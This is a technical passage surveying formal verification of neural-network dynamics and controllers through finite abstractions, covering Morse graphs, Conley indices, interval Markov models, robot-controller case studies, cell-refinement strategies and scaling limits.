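The last run stopped early because the next round of splitting needed more than the computer's 18 gigabytes of memory. In a separate test, Tabbara and colleagues simulated the constant-speed car from one random state in each of 983,988 cells that the model had marked as able to reach the target safely. Every simulation succeeded. This supports the model's soundness but doesn't measure how many other such cells the model failed to mark.

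In *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the success probability computed from a finite model with the success rate in 100 simulated flights. The system was a linear quadcopter with random disturbances, again without a neural network. The controller brought ten of its twelve coordinates back to zero every 2.5 seconds, so the grid had to cover only the horizontal position.

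| Course | Simulated success rate | Lower bound from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 91% | 99.5% |
| Eth+mit | 59% | 72% |
| Zigzag | 44% | 0.3% |
| Balls | 10% | 0.0002% |
| Labyrinth | 40% | 0.3% |

The large gaps arise on courses with long paths and narrow passages. At each of up to 40 steps, the model uses the worst cell near the one the quadcopter reaches, so small losses compound. A loss of 12 per cent per step would reduce 44 per cent to 0.3 per cent over 40 steps. Schmid and colleagues note that a finer grid can narrow the gap.

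On the first two courses, the supposed lower bound is higher than the simulated rate. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to statistical error. The test flights can hardly be the main cause, since nine failures in 100 flights would almost never happen if the true probability of success were 99.5 per cent. The transition probabilities were estimated from only 200 simulated flights per command, and the program then chose the commands that looked best on those estimates, which favours commands whose samples happened to go well. A bound computed this way isn't a guarantee unless it allows for the sampling error.

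### Behaviour and mechanism

All these measures concern behaviour, meaning which states follow which. Researchers who study the inside of networks instead use "faithfulness" to mean whether an explanation describes how the network computes its output. Causal abstraction tests this by intervening inside the network. In an interchange intervention, a program runs the network on one input but replaces some internal values with those from another input. It makes the corresponding replacement in a proposed algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) measures faithfulness as the share of interventions in which they do.

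The two formulas for the tent map show the difference. On [0, 1], 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2) and 1 − relu(2x − 1) − relu(1 − 2x) have identical outputs, so with exact reachable sets they have identical transition graphs. Each contains one neuron that is active only to the right of 1/2. If we run both networks on the input 0.25 but set this neuron to the value it has at 0.75, the first outputs −0.5 and the second outputs 0, a difference that no transition graph could have predicted.

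Pîslar and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They could locate each number separately in the first four layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, hypotheses such as "the network has already added the first two numbers" were only partly accurate.

The hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers in one step had perfect accuracy in every layer, because it has no intermediate stage that could be wrong. Like the one-cell graph, it gets a perfect score by giving almost no information about the network. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report how many inputs they can explain using hypotheses with some internal structure, and this number falls as they require greater faithfulness.

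## What the graph says about long-run behaviour

A transition graph may predict poorly after a few steps, as the tent map shows. It can still show where states settle in the long run, because this depends only on which cells lead back to themselves and which are never revisited once left.

The tent map is a dull example here. Its five-edge graph on thirds has a path from every cell to every other, and because the map is chaotic on the whole interval, smaller cells wouldn't separate anything either. A better example is a function from Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow (2025), in *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*, which a network with two neurons can compute:

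f_θ(x) = 2·relu(x − 1/2) − 2·relu(x − (θ + 1)/2).

The function is 0 up to x = 1/2, rises with slope 2 until it reaches θ, and then stays at θ. With θ = 1.4, it has fixed points at 0, 1 and 1.4, which are states that the network maps to themselves. States below 1 end up at 0, and states above 1 end up at 1.4.

### Components and the Morse graph

Divide the region [−0.5, 1.9] into twelve cells of width 0.2 and name each cell by its centre, so that cell 0.8 is [0.7, 0.9]. With exact reachable sets, the graph for θ = 1.4 is:

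| Cells | Reachable set | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | [0, 0.4] | 0, 0.2, 0.4 |
| 0.8 | [0.4, 0.8] | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| 1 | [0.8, 1.2] | 0.8, 1, 1.2 |
| 1.2 | [1.2, 1.4] | 1.2, 1.4 |
| 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A strongly connected component is a maximal set of cells in which every cell has a path to every other. It is recurrent if it contains at least one edge, which may be a self-loop. Contracting each component to a single node leaves a graph without cycles. The Morse graph contains only the recurrent components, ordered by which can reach which. Tarjan's algorithm finds the components in time proportional to the number of cells plus edges, so this step takes little time compared with computing the enclosures.

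In the example, the recurrent components are the single cells 0, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. Cell 1 is at the top of the Morse graph. One branch leads down from it through 0.8 to 0, and the other through 1.2 to 1.4.

If a trajectory visits a cell twice, the graph has a path from that cell back to itself, so the cell belongs to a recurrent component. A trajectory can therefore visit each cell outside the recurrent components at most once. There are seven such cells here, so a trajectory spends at most seven steps in them. No path can return to a component after leaving it, so every trajectory that remains in the region eventually enters a recurrent component that it never leaves. All fixed points and cycles of the network lie in these components.

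A component at the bottom of the Morse graph has no edges to cells outside it. If the graph includes edges to cells that an enclosure only touches, the network maps such a component into its own interior, which makes the component an attracting block. It remains an attracting block after any sufficiently small change to the network, because the outputs still don't reach its border.

*Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for finding the region of attraction, the set of states that end up in a given attractor. If a cell can reach only one recurrent component, and that component is a bottom one, every state in the cell ends up there. In the example, this proves that everything in [−0.5, 0.7] goes to cell 0 and everything in [1.3, 1.9] goes to cell 1.4. Cells 0.8, 1 and 1.2 remain undecided.

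### Components where nothing recurs

Cells 0.8 and 1.2 are undecided because of their self-loops, although no trajectory stays in either of them. Cell 0.8 has a loop because the state 0.85 moves to 0.7, which is in the same cell, but the next state, 0.4, is outside it. The self-loop test described earlier, which repeatedly encloses the outputs that remain in a cell, confirms that every trajectory leaves both cells. For cell 0.8, the first round leaves [0.7, 0.8] and the second leaves nothing. The program can then assign cell 0.8 to the attractor at 0 and, by the same argument, cell 1.2 to the attractor at 1.4. Only cell 1 stays undecided, which is unavoidable because it contains states with three different long-run behaviours.

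Loose enclosures do more harm when they merge components. In cell 1.4, interval arithmetic gives [1.6, 2] for the first term and [0.2, 0.6] for the second, so its enclosure is [1, 1.8], while the network sends the whole cell to the point 1.4. The enclosure touches cell 1, which adds an edge back to the top of the Morse graph. Cells 1 to 1.8 now form one component with a path out to 0, and the attractor at 1.4 is no longer a bottom component. The graph is still sound, but we can't use it to prove that any state settles at 1.4. Linear bounds avoid this error because both neurons are active throughout cell 1.4.

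### The Conley index

A recurrent component is only a place where recurrence is possible. The Conley index can sometimes prove that something really stays there.

The index of a component depends on two sets. The larger contains every cell the component can reach, including its own cells, and the smaller is the same set without the component. The network maps each set into itself. The index records how the network acts on the connected pieces, loops and higher-dimensional holes of the larger set after the smaller one is shrunk to a single point. Features that disappear after repeated application of the network don't count. If no features remain, the index is trivial.

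For cell 1 in the example, the larger set is [−0.1, 1.5] and the smaller one consists of [−0.1, 0.9] and [1.1, 1.5]. Shrinking the smaller set to a single point joins the ends of [0.9, 1.1] into a loop. The network stretches this interval over itself, so it carries the loop once around itself, and the index is not trivial. This proves that the cell contains a non-empty invariant set, which the network maps exactly onto itself. Here that set is the unstable fixed point at 1.

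For cell 0.8, the larger set is [−0.1, 0.9] and the smaller one is [−0.1, 0.7]. Shrinking the smaller set to a point leaves an interval attached to that point at one end. This has no loop, so the index is trivial. The component may therefore be spurious, but a trivial index doesn't prove that it is empty. In an example from Gameiro and colleagues with θ = 1.5, a coarser choice of blocks puts the fixed points 1 and 1.5 into one component. Its index is trivial, although it contains both points and everything between them.

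### One, two or three fixed points

Values of θ near 1 show why a graph can be more reliable than a count of fixed points. When θ is slightly below 1, the only fixed point is 0. When θ = 1, the fixed points are 0 and 1, and when θ is slightly above 1, they are 0, 1 and θ. A network trained on data from f₁ could compute any of these functions, however small its error, so no positive error bound is enough to determine the number of fixed points.

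Take θ = 0.97, 1 and 1.03 with the same twelve cells. To allow for the difference between the network and f₁, extend every reachable set by a margin of 0.04 at each end. All three networks then have exactly the same graph:

| θ | Fixed points | Recurrent components | What cell 1 contains | Index of cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 → 0.8 → 0 | No invariant set | Trivial |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 → 0.8 → 0 | One fixed point | Trivial |
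| 1.03 | 0, 1 and 1.03 | 1 → 0.8 → 0 | Two fixed points and the states between them | Trivial |

In each case the graph shows the attractor at 0, a possible recurrent region near 1, and that states can move from that region to the attractor but not back. It does not show how many fixed points lie near 1. The trivial index is appropriate for the region near 1, since a small change to the network can remove all recurrence there.

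Gameiro and colleagues also describe a graph for θ slightly above 1 that has separate nodes for 1 and θ, with no edge from θ back to 1. Such a graph is possible only without the margin, because f₁ sends θ to 1 and any graph that is sound for f₁ needs that edge.

Their main theorem generalises the example. Let f be a continuous map that sends a bounded region into its own interior. A Morse representation of f is a finite collection of separate invariant sets, ordered so that every other trajectory with an unlimited past and future moves down from one set to another. In the example, the sets could be the points 0 and 1, with 1 above 0. For any Morse representation of f, there is a ρ such that if a piecewise linear network differs from f by less than ρ everywhere in the region, a program can use the network to compute a Morse graph that maps onto the representation. Every invariant set then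 has at least one node, and the mapping preserves the order. The Conley indices of the invariant sets can also be recovered.

The Morse graph may have more nodes than the representation, either because some are spurious or because the network reveals finer structure than the representation requires. The map merges the surplus nodes. For f₁, it sends node 0 to the fixed point 0 and node 1 to the fixed point 1, and it can send the spurious node 0.8 to either one.

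The theorem gives no value for ρ, because ρ depends on the unknown map f. For each attracting block N of f that the proof uses, let τ be the distance from f(N) to the boundary of N. Let a be a distance by which N can grow without its image growing by more than τ/4. The proof requires ρ to be less than both a and τ/4, and the cells to be smaller than ρ.

The function f₁ maps the whole block [−0.5, 4/9] to 0, so τ = 4/9 and τ/4 = 1/9. Extending the block by 1/9 extends its image to [0, 1/9], so a = 1/9 as well. The whole region gives a weaker limit of 1/8. Any error below 1/9 is therefore small enough if the cells are also narrower than 1/9. The cells in the example are wider than that, but their graph already has the right form.

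For an unknown f, finite data don't determine τ or a. Gameiro and colleagues note that the borders between regions of attraction can be extremely complicated, and they see no way to give a sharp value for the margin ρ in general. A very large margin is always safe, but it connects every cell to every other and leaves a single node. Questions about the network alone don't require ρ, because a sound graph already describes the network.

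Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning*, tested a related method on known differential equations. They trained 100 networks per system to predict which attractor a starting point leads to, then built candidate attracting regions from the networks' linear pieces. The Conley indices were correct for all 100 networks on a system with two coordinates and two stable fixed points, 98 on one with four coordinates, and 97 on one with six. On a system with two circular attractors, only 31 networks gave the correct indices, but these included all the networks with a sufficiently small test error. For the system with six coordinates, a low test error did not reliably indicate success. The experiments don't prove that the regions are attracting.

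### What remains as the cells shrink

Smaller cells do not always remove spurious components. With the cells centred on 0 and 1 as before, the cell just left of the one around 1 has a false self-loop at every cell width h. However, this cell lies within 3h/2 of the fixed point at 1, so the false recurrence approaches a truly recurrent point as h shrinks.

A state is chain recurrent if, for every positive error size, some trajectory with errors of at most that size at each step leaves the state and returns to it. Vieira, Granados and colleagues cite earlier theory for the general result that all chain recurrent states lie in the recurrent components, as long as the graph includes cells that the reachable sets only touch. Conversely, a cycle in the graph is a closed trajectory of the network with a small error at each step. These errors vanish as the cell width h and the excess e go to zero,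 so only chain recurrent states remain in recurrent components at every scale.

Earlier work used Osipenko's symbolic image to locate chain recurrent states. Hruska, in *Rigorous numerical models for the dynamics of complex Henon mappings*, notes that Osipenko and Campbell used it for continuous maps with a continuous inverse. The tent map and most networks with ReLUs have no inverse. *Lattice Structures for Attractors II* (2014), by Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst, requires only that the map be continuous. Building on their 2005 work, it defines a convergent sequence of graphs as one in which the cell diameter and a bound on the excess both go to zero.

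Eslami, Eramian and colleagues (2021) write in *Extracting Global Dynamics of Loss Landscape in Deep Learning Models* that computational effort is therefore the only obstacle to recovering a given Morse graph of the true map. That effort can be large, since the theory doesn't specify how small the cells must be. Hruska gives explicit error estimates, but for a particular family of polynomial maps. *Computation of Attractor Lattices for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the convergence result to some systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps.

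### Robot controllers

Vieira, Granados and colleagues applied Morse graphs to simulated robots. For each cell, their program runs the controlled robot from every corner for a fixed time and draws a ball around each end state. The radius is Ld/2, where d is the cell's diameter and L is the Lipschitz constant of the motion over that time. Every point of a cell is within d/2 of some corner, so the balls together contain every end state reached from the cell if L is correct.

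The running time between two states matters as much as the cell size. If the time is very short, states hardly move, so every cell has a loop and edges to its neighbours, and the whole region becomes one component. A longer time can spread the outputs over more cells.

The comparison method was a Lyapunov neural network, which learns a function that decreases as the robot approaches its goal. The table gives the share of the true region of attraction that each method found and the number of simulation steps it used. The true region comes from simulations on a fine grid. The Morse graphs used 65,536 cells for the pendulum and 1,048,576 for the other robots. LQR is a standard linear controller.

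| Robot and controller | Coordinates | Morse graph | Steps | Lyapunov network | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 2 | 97.5% | 6.6 million | 97.5% | 667 million |
| Pendulum, learned | 2 | 98.5% | 6.6 million | 30.2% | 342 million |
| Car, LQR | 3 | 0% | 520 million | 7.6% | 9.9 million |
| Car, hand-designed | 3 | 86.7% | 13 million | 10.2% | 37.5 million |
| Car, learned | 3 | 100% | 520 million | 91.5% | 705 million |
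| Two-link arm, LQR | 4 | 96.4% | 1.1 billion | 89.1% | 5.7 billion |
| Two-link arm, learned then LQR | 4 | 98.8% | 2.1 billion | 13.8% | 533 million |

The Morse graph was far better on the learned pendulum controller and on the combined controller for the arm. According to the paper, the Morse graph needs one or two orders of magnitude less computation, but the reduction is that large only in the two pendulum rows, and in two other rows the Morse graph needed more steps.

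The 0 per cent for the car is expected from a sound method that lacks resolution. The graph had one attractor covering 74 per cent of the region, so it couldn't show that any state reaches the goal. It made no false claims, whereas the comparison methods wrongly counted some states as reaching the goal. For the car's learned controller, a coarse grid showed a ring-shaped attractor, because the car drives a loop when it arrives facing the wrong way. With a finer grid, the attractor shrank and the graph showed that these trajectories were long but not endless.

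The researchers also used the graph to improve a hand-designed controller that failed from some starting positions. They added a second controller that first drives the car to a point from which the original succeeds. According to the new Morse graph, the combination works from the whole region.

All of this depends on L, which the study only estimated. An estimate that is too low can remove real edges. In the tent map's cell [0.4, 0.6], for example, both corners map to 0.8. The correct value L = 2 gives the enclosure [0.6, 1], but L = 1 gives [0.7, 0.9] and misses the outputs of all states between 0.45 and 0.55. Without a proven upper bound on L, the components and regions are still correct for the graph, but they may be wrong for the robot. The paper suggests running the robot from more points in each cell, but the number of points needed also depends on L.

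### Confidence instead of certainty

*Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), by a group with many of the same members, replaces most of the simulations with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The method draws edges from each cell to every cell that meets either of two boxes. One box contains the predictions for the cell's corners, and the other is a confidence region around the prediction for its centre.

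The method found the whole region of attraction for the learned car controller in 10,000 simulation steps, compared with 520 million for the earlier method. For the pendulum with LQR, it found 91 per cent of the region in 120,000 steps. At first it wrongly assigned up to 2 per cent of the state space to the region, but these errors disappeared after 900 more samples. For a lunar lander, it found 79 per cent of the region and wrongly included between 1 and 22 per cent of the state space. The authors explain that the lander violates the model's assumptions.

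The confidence level applies to the centre of each cell separately, and only if the robot's motion follows the assumed statistical model. With 65,536 cells and 95 per cent confidence, the true outputs of about 3,300 centres would on average lie outside their confidence regions. Some of these errors may be harmless because the cells' edges cover the true outputs anyway, but the method doesn't give a 95 per cent probability that the whole Morse graph is correct.

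Eslami and colleagues used a Gaussian process in the same way to study how networks learn. The state was two weights of a small network, and each step was a whole training run. With more passes through the data, the Morse graph changed from one node to two, which may mean that some starting weights take longer to settle.

### Graphs in a learned space

A grid is infeasible for a robot with dozens of coordinates, so *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) trains three networks together. An encoder compresses the robot's state to two numbers, a decoder reconstructs the state from them, and a third network predicts the next pair of numbers. The third network is a network map with two coordinates, and the program computes its Morse graph.

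The table shows how well the method predicted success on new trajectories. Precision is the share of predicted successes that were real, and recall is the share of real successes that the method predicted.

| Robot | Coordinates | Training trajectories | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 1,024 | 94% | 85% |
| Pole on a cart | 5 | 1,440 | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
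| Three-fingered hand | 96 | 3,072 | 90% | 97% |

The results for the first two robots are more convincing, because their controllers succeeded from only 15 to 35 per cent of the starting states. The humanoid's and the hand's controllers succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so a rule that always predicts success would also score well. For example, when the encoder used three numbers for the humanoid, the program returned the entire learned space as the region of attraction, which amounts to always predicting success, and this gave a precision of 89 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. With two numbers the precision was 91 per cent, which is only slightly higher.

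The guarantee from the 2022 study holds only for the third network, and only if L is a true upper bound for it. It doesn't extend to the robot, because the encoder and the predictions can both be wrong, and the authors state that their estimate isn't conservative. They also restarted every training run that produced fewer than two attractors. Using a more cautious L, four times the original value, reduced recall for the humanoid from 91 to 48 per cent and raised precision by only one percentage point.

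Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *V-MORALS*, replaced the robot's state with short sequences of images. For the humanoid, encoding each sequence as two numbers gave 91 per cent precision and 38 per cent recall, while three numbers gave 100 and 73 per cent. With three numbers, adding noise to the images reduced the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.84 to 0.30.

The paper's definition of a region of attraction is too weak to support its claim of a formal guarantee. The definition includes every cell with a path to the attractor, while the 2022 rule requires that the cell can reach no other recurrent component. In the graph of f_θ with θ = 1.4, cell 1 has paths to both attractors, so the paper's definition places it in both regions, although no state in the cell can end up in both attractors.

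## Choosing and refining the cells

A grid of width 0.1 on a unit cube has 10⁵ cells in five dimensions and 10¹⁰ in ten. If enclosing the outputs of one cell takes a millisecond, the first grid takes under two minutes and the second about four months. An interval Markov model also needs probability bounds for every pair of cells. At eight bytes each, the bounds for one action take 160 gigabytes in five dimensions and 10¹⁰ times as much in ten. Storing the bounds separately for each coordinate, as Nazeri and colleagues do, would shrink the larger table to 16 terabytes, but the program would still have to analyse the network on ten billion cells.

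Most of those cells may not need to be small. Suppose a flat boundary separates safe states from unsafe ones, and only the cells along it must have width 0.1. In five dimensions there are about 10⁴ of these cells, a tenth of the full grid. At width 0.01, they make up a hundredth of it. Using small cells only along the boundary therefore takes roughly as many small cells as a full grid with one fewer dimension. The number still grows exponentially with dimension, and the saving depends on the rule that places the cells.

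### Splitting where the data are

Yang and colleagues place cells according to sampled trajectories. If Nᵢ of N samples lie in cell i, the partition has the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, with pᵢ = Nᵢ/N.

For a given number of cells, the entropy is highest when every cell holds the same number of samples. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the whole working zone as one open cell.
2. Take the open cell with the longest side and halve that side.
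3. Count the samples N₁ and N₂ in the two halves and compute the increase in entropy, ΔH.
4. If ΔH reaches a chosen threshold, replace the cell by its halves. Otherwise keep it whole and close it.
5. Stop when the longest side of any open cell is below a chosen minimum.

From the definition of entropy, the increase is

ΔH = [N₁ log₂(Nᵢ/N₁) + N₂ log₂(Nᵢ/N₂)] / N.

The paper's printed formula divides by Nᵢ instead of N, which changes the choice of cells. For example, if there are 10,000 samples, one cell might contain 1,000 of them, with 900 in one half of the cell, and another might contain ten, with five in each half. Dividing by N gives 0.047 for the first cell and 0.001 for the second, while dividing by Nᵢ gives 0.47 and 1. Only dividing by N favours cells with many samples. Under the printed formula, a cell with two samples gets the highest possible value if they lie in different halves.

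The rule takes little computation because it requires no analysis of the network. But the places with the most samples may not have the largest error. For example, when θ = 1.4 in the function f_θ from the previous section, states below 1 settle at 0 and states above 1 settle at 1.4. If 100 trajectories of 100 states each start at random points of the region, only about 17 of the 10,000 samples will lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Splitting this interval raises the entropy by at most 0.0017, so the program will probably leave it whole, even though a small difference between states there can determine whether they settle at 0 or 1.4.

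The rule can also stop too early. If all samples in a cell lie in one half, splitting the cell does not increase the entropy, although Yang and colleagues write that a split always does. The program then stops splitting the cell, even if the next cut would have divided the samples evenly.

### Splitting where the outcome is uncertain

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* uses the finite model itself to find the cells that matter. Adams and colleagues start with large cells, build the interval model, and compute the lowest and highest probability of success from each cell. They then split a fixed number of cells with the highest scores and repeat the process. The score of a cell q is

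(p_max(q) − p_min(q)) · Σ (P_max(q′, a, q) − P_min(q′, a, q)),

where the sum runs over all actions a and all cells q′ from which the state might enter q. The first factor measures how uncertain the outcome is from q, and the second how uncertain the transitions into q are.

For example, suppose the probability of success from one cell lies between 0.2 and 0.9, and the intervals for entering it have a total width of 0.5. Its score is 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.35. A second cell has a probability of success between 0.4 and 0.6 and a total incoming width of 2, so its score is 0.4. The program splits the second cell first, because its uncertainty affects more of the other cells. (The printed formula subtracts the upper probability of success from the lower one. Taken literally, it would give the highest score, zero, to cells with nothing left to settle.)

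A cell that the state rarely enters gets a low score even if its outcome is very uncertain. That is reasonable for improving the model as a whole, but an engineer who cares about one starting cell may have to split it by hand.

To choose the direction of the cut, the program applies the linear bounds on the network to the edges of the cell and cuts across the dimension in which the edges grow by the largest factor. Since the bounds are linear, parallel edges all grow by the same factor, so the program needs only one calculation for each combination of dimension, bound and action.

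This factor doesn't depend on how long the side already is, so the rule can produce lopsided cells. If the network sends (x, y) to (3x, 2y), the rule cuts x every time, and the outputs never get narrower in y. Comparing the lengths of the stretched edges instead of the factors would avoid this.

Refining a model takes much less computation than rebuilding it. If one cell in a model with 10,000 cells is split in two, only the two new cells need new bounds on the network. About 40,000 pairs of cells per action need new probabilities, compared with 100 million for the whole model.

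### Splitting where the policy changes

For random policies, Bacci and Parker split each set of states until its spread, the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds on any action's probability, falls below a threshold. For each set, the program does the following:

1. Run the network on 1,000 random states from the set.
2. If the sampled probabilities of some action already differ by more than the threshold, go to step 4.
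3. Otherwise, compute bounds on the probabilities with two mixed-integer programs per action. If the spread is below the threshold, accept the set.
4. Choose the action with the widest spread, find the best cut, and repeat the procedure on both parts.

A wide spread among the samples proves that the true spread is wide, so the slow exact calculation is necessary only when the samples look uniform.

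To find the cut, the program sorts the samples along each permitted direction. Let yᵢ be the probability of the chosen action at the i-th of m samples. A cut after the k-th sample has the cross-entropy

−(1/m) · [log y₁ + … + log yₖ + log(1 − yₖ₊₁) + … + log(1 − yₘ)].

This value is low if the action is likely before the cut and unlikely after it. For four samples with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, a cut in the middle gives 0.16, and a cut after the first sample gives 0.51. The program uses the direction and position with the lowest value, but enforces a minimum slice thickness.

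The threshold controls the trade-off between size and precision. The table gives the results without merging for the car that must not hit the car in front.

| Shape | States, threshold 0.5 | Bound on failure | Minutes | States, threshold 0.33 | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
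| Chosen directions | 6,178 | 0.16 | 48 | 14,626 | 0.038 | 113 |

Lowering the threshold made the models between two and three times as large and the bounds about four times as low.

The spread measures only how much the policy varies. If the policy is nearly constant over a large region, the rule does not split that region, even if the next states are widely scattered. A program could fix this by also limiting the size of the enclosure for the next states.

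### Cutting along the network's kinks

A ReLU network is piecewise affine, so cells that follow its pieces have exact enclosures. For max(x, y), one cut along the square's diagonal removes the error that box-shaped cells leave, however small they are.

This removes the excess but not the other two errors, forgetting and rounding. The tent map sends each of its two pieces, [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1], onto all of [0, 1], so the graph on these two cells has all four possible edges and rules out no transitions. The pieces therefore need further splitting, though there may already be too many of them. A hidden layer of 300 neurons can divide a five-dimensional space into almost 20 billion pieces. The pieces are also not boxes, so checking whether a set of outputs meets a cell requires solving a linear program instead of comparing bounds.

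It is usually more efficient to keep the boxes and split them at the kinks only while computing the edges, as branch and bound does. The program can discard the pieces once it has the edges, so they don't enlarge the model.

### Splitting where a bad path breaks

Counterexample-guided refinement starts from the question the model has to answer. For a safety question, the loop is:

1. Search the graph for a path from a starting cell to a forbidden cell. If there is none, the network is safe.
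2. Test whether the network can follow the path. If it can, the network is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, find the cell where the path breaks. Split it to separate the states that the path can reach from the states that take the next edge.
4. Recompute the affected edges and start again.

Suppose the tent map has the cells A = [0, 0.4) and B = [0.4, 1], and the state must never go from A to B and straight back to A. The path A, B, A is spurious because states coming from A land below 0.8, while only states in B above 0.8 move to A. The program therefore splits B at 0.8. There is no edge from A to the upper part of B, so the forbidden path disappears. This split also removes all other spurious finite paths, apart from border points.

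Before splitting a cell, a program should check whether the path contains a spurious edge, such as 2→1 in the interval graph on thirds. Tighter bounds can remove such an edge without adding a cell. The program should split a cell only when every edge on the path is real but no trajectory can follow them in order.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this loop for networks that choose among a few actions. For their 2022 program, Vinzent and colleagues had to write the conditions that define the cells by hand. That program ran fastest with a moderate number of conditions, because having few made the cells large and each solver query slow, while having many made the number of cells grow rapidly. The new program starts with no conditions, so all states share one cell, and adds conditions only when a false path requires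 them.

For each bad path, the program first checks whether the environment allows the sequence of actions. If it does, the program picks one matching sequence of states and runs the network on each state. Suppose the path requires the action "left" but the network chooses "right" at the state x = 2, y = 5. The program then looks in the same cell for a state where the network chooses "left" and the path can continue, for example x = 4, y = 5. It adds the condition x < 4, which puts the two states in different cells. If the previous action lowered x by 1, it also adds x < 5, so that the model separates the two cases one step earlier.

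The program tests only one sequence of states per path, so it may miss a real one. The loop still finds the correct answer eventually, because each round separates at least two states that shared a cell, and bounded integer variables allow only finitely many states. With continuous states, the program can keep splitting a cell forever. The margins in Liu's theorem, described earlier, are one way to guarantee that the splitting stops.

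The tests covered 27 policies for moving blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Within 12 hours per policy, the program proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe. The methods of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, proved none of the policies safe, although they found some of the unsafe paths faster.

Proofs took much longer for larger networks. For one task with six blocks, the time rose from 4 minutes with 16 neurons per layer to 99 minutes with 64. The largest successful proof used 128 conditions, but Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80.

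Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to limits on the probability of failure. This makes refinement harder. A single path is often too improbable to exceed a limit such as 1 per cent, so the evidence against a policy may consist of many paths, and these can be false for different reasons. They also obtained upper and lower bounds on this probability by running the program repeatedly with different limits.

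### Training the network on the cells

Engineers can also choose the cells first and then train the network to fit them. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) trains a controller on a finite set of cells and then uses the same cells for model checking. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) puts an extra layer in front of the network that replaces each state with the lower and upper limits of its cell. Training leaves this layer unchanged. All states in a cell therefore lead to the same action, and a program can find that action by running the network once, without relaxation. This works for networks of any size and with any activation function.

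In one example from the paper, a system with two coordinates, the established tool Polar approximates both the network and the motion by polynomials with error margins. Between the third and fourth steps, the margin grew from 0.98 to 4.47 for the network and from 0.17 to 0.46 for the motion. The extra layer would reduce the network's margin to zero.

The finite model of the whole system is still not exact. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller chooses u = 0.05 throughout the cell [0.2, 0.3). The next states fill [0.25, 0.35), which overlaps two cells of width 0.1, so the graph has two edges from this cell and doesn't show which one a given state takes.

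If the network predicts the next state itself, the extra layer does make the model exact, because each cell then leads to a single point and so has one successor. But the network now computes a different function. For example, if we divide [0, 1] into ten cells and apply the tent map to the centre of the cell instead of the state, the output soon repeats the cycle 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 from any start. The graph describes this new map exactly, but the tent map's chaotic behaviour is gone, because with N cells every trajectory must start repeating within N steps.

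For a controller, the drawback is that the action can't respond to differences within a cell, which matters most near a target that the system has to hold precisely. Smaller cells reduce this problem but enlarge the model. *Learning on Abstract Domains* reports performance comparable to ordinary training on four classical control problems, and Tian and colleagues also report comparable rewards. These results are encouraging for small control tasks, where a moderately fine grid is practical.

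Trainify, a 2022 tool, combines this kind of training with counterexample-guided refinement. It trains on large cells, checks the required properties, splits the cells where a property fails, and trains again. Retraining can change the action in any cell, so Trainify has to check the whole model again after each round. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) presents a competing method and reports that it needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks. The paper also says that Trainify's verification should be faster, since Trainify treats the network as a black box.

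None of this verifies a network already in use, but an engineer could round such a network's input to the centre of its cell without retraining it. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and the cells have width h, rounding changes each output by at most Lh/2. The guarantee would then hold for the controller with rounding, so the engineer would have to install the rounding too.

### How large the models get

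These methods have mostly handled systems with a handful of coordinates. Adams and colleagues reached five, with 500 hidden neurons per network and about 15,000 cells. In 2026, Nazeri and colleagues described four coordinates as previously out of reach for finite models built from data. For their robot, with 810,000 cells and no neural network, the precision of the result depended on the number of samples:

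| Samples per cell and action | Guaranteed probability of success | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 79% | 25 minutes |
| 25,000 | 87% | 137 minutes |

The last row required about 182 billion simulated transitions, because the robot had nine actions. Raising the guarantee from 79 to 87 per cent took five times as many samples and more than five times as much computing time. For a network with known weights and noise, a program can compute the probabilities without sampling, but it still has to process every cell.

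Compressing the state to two or three learned numbers, as in *MORALS*, makes systems with dozens of coordinates manageable, but the guarantee then covers only the compressed model.

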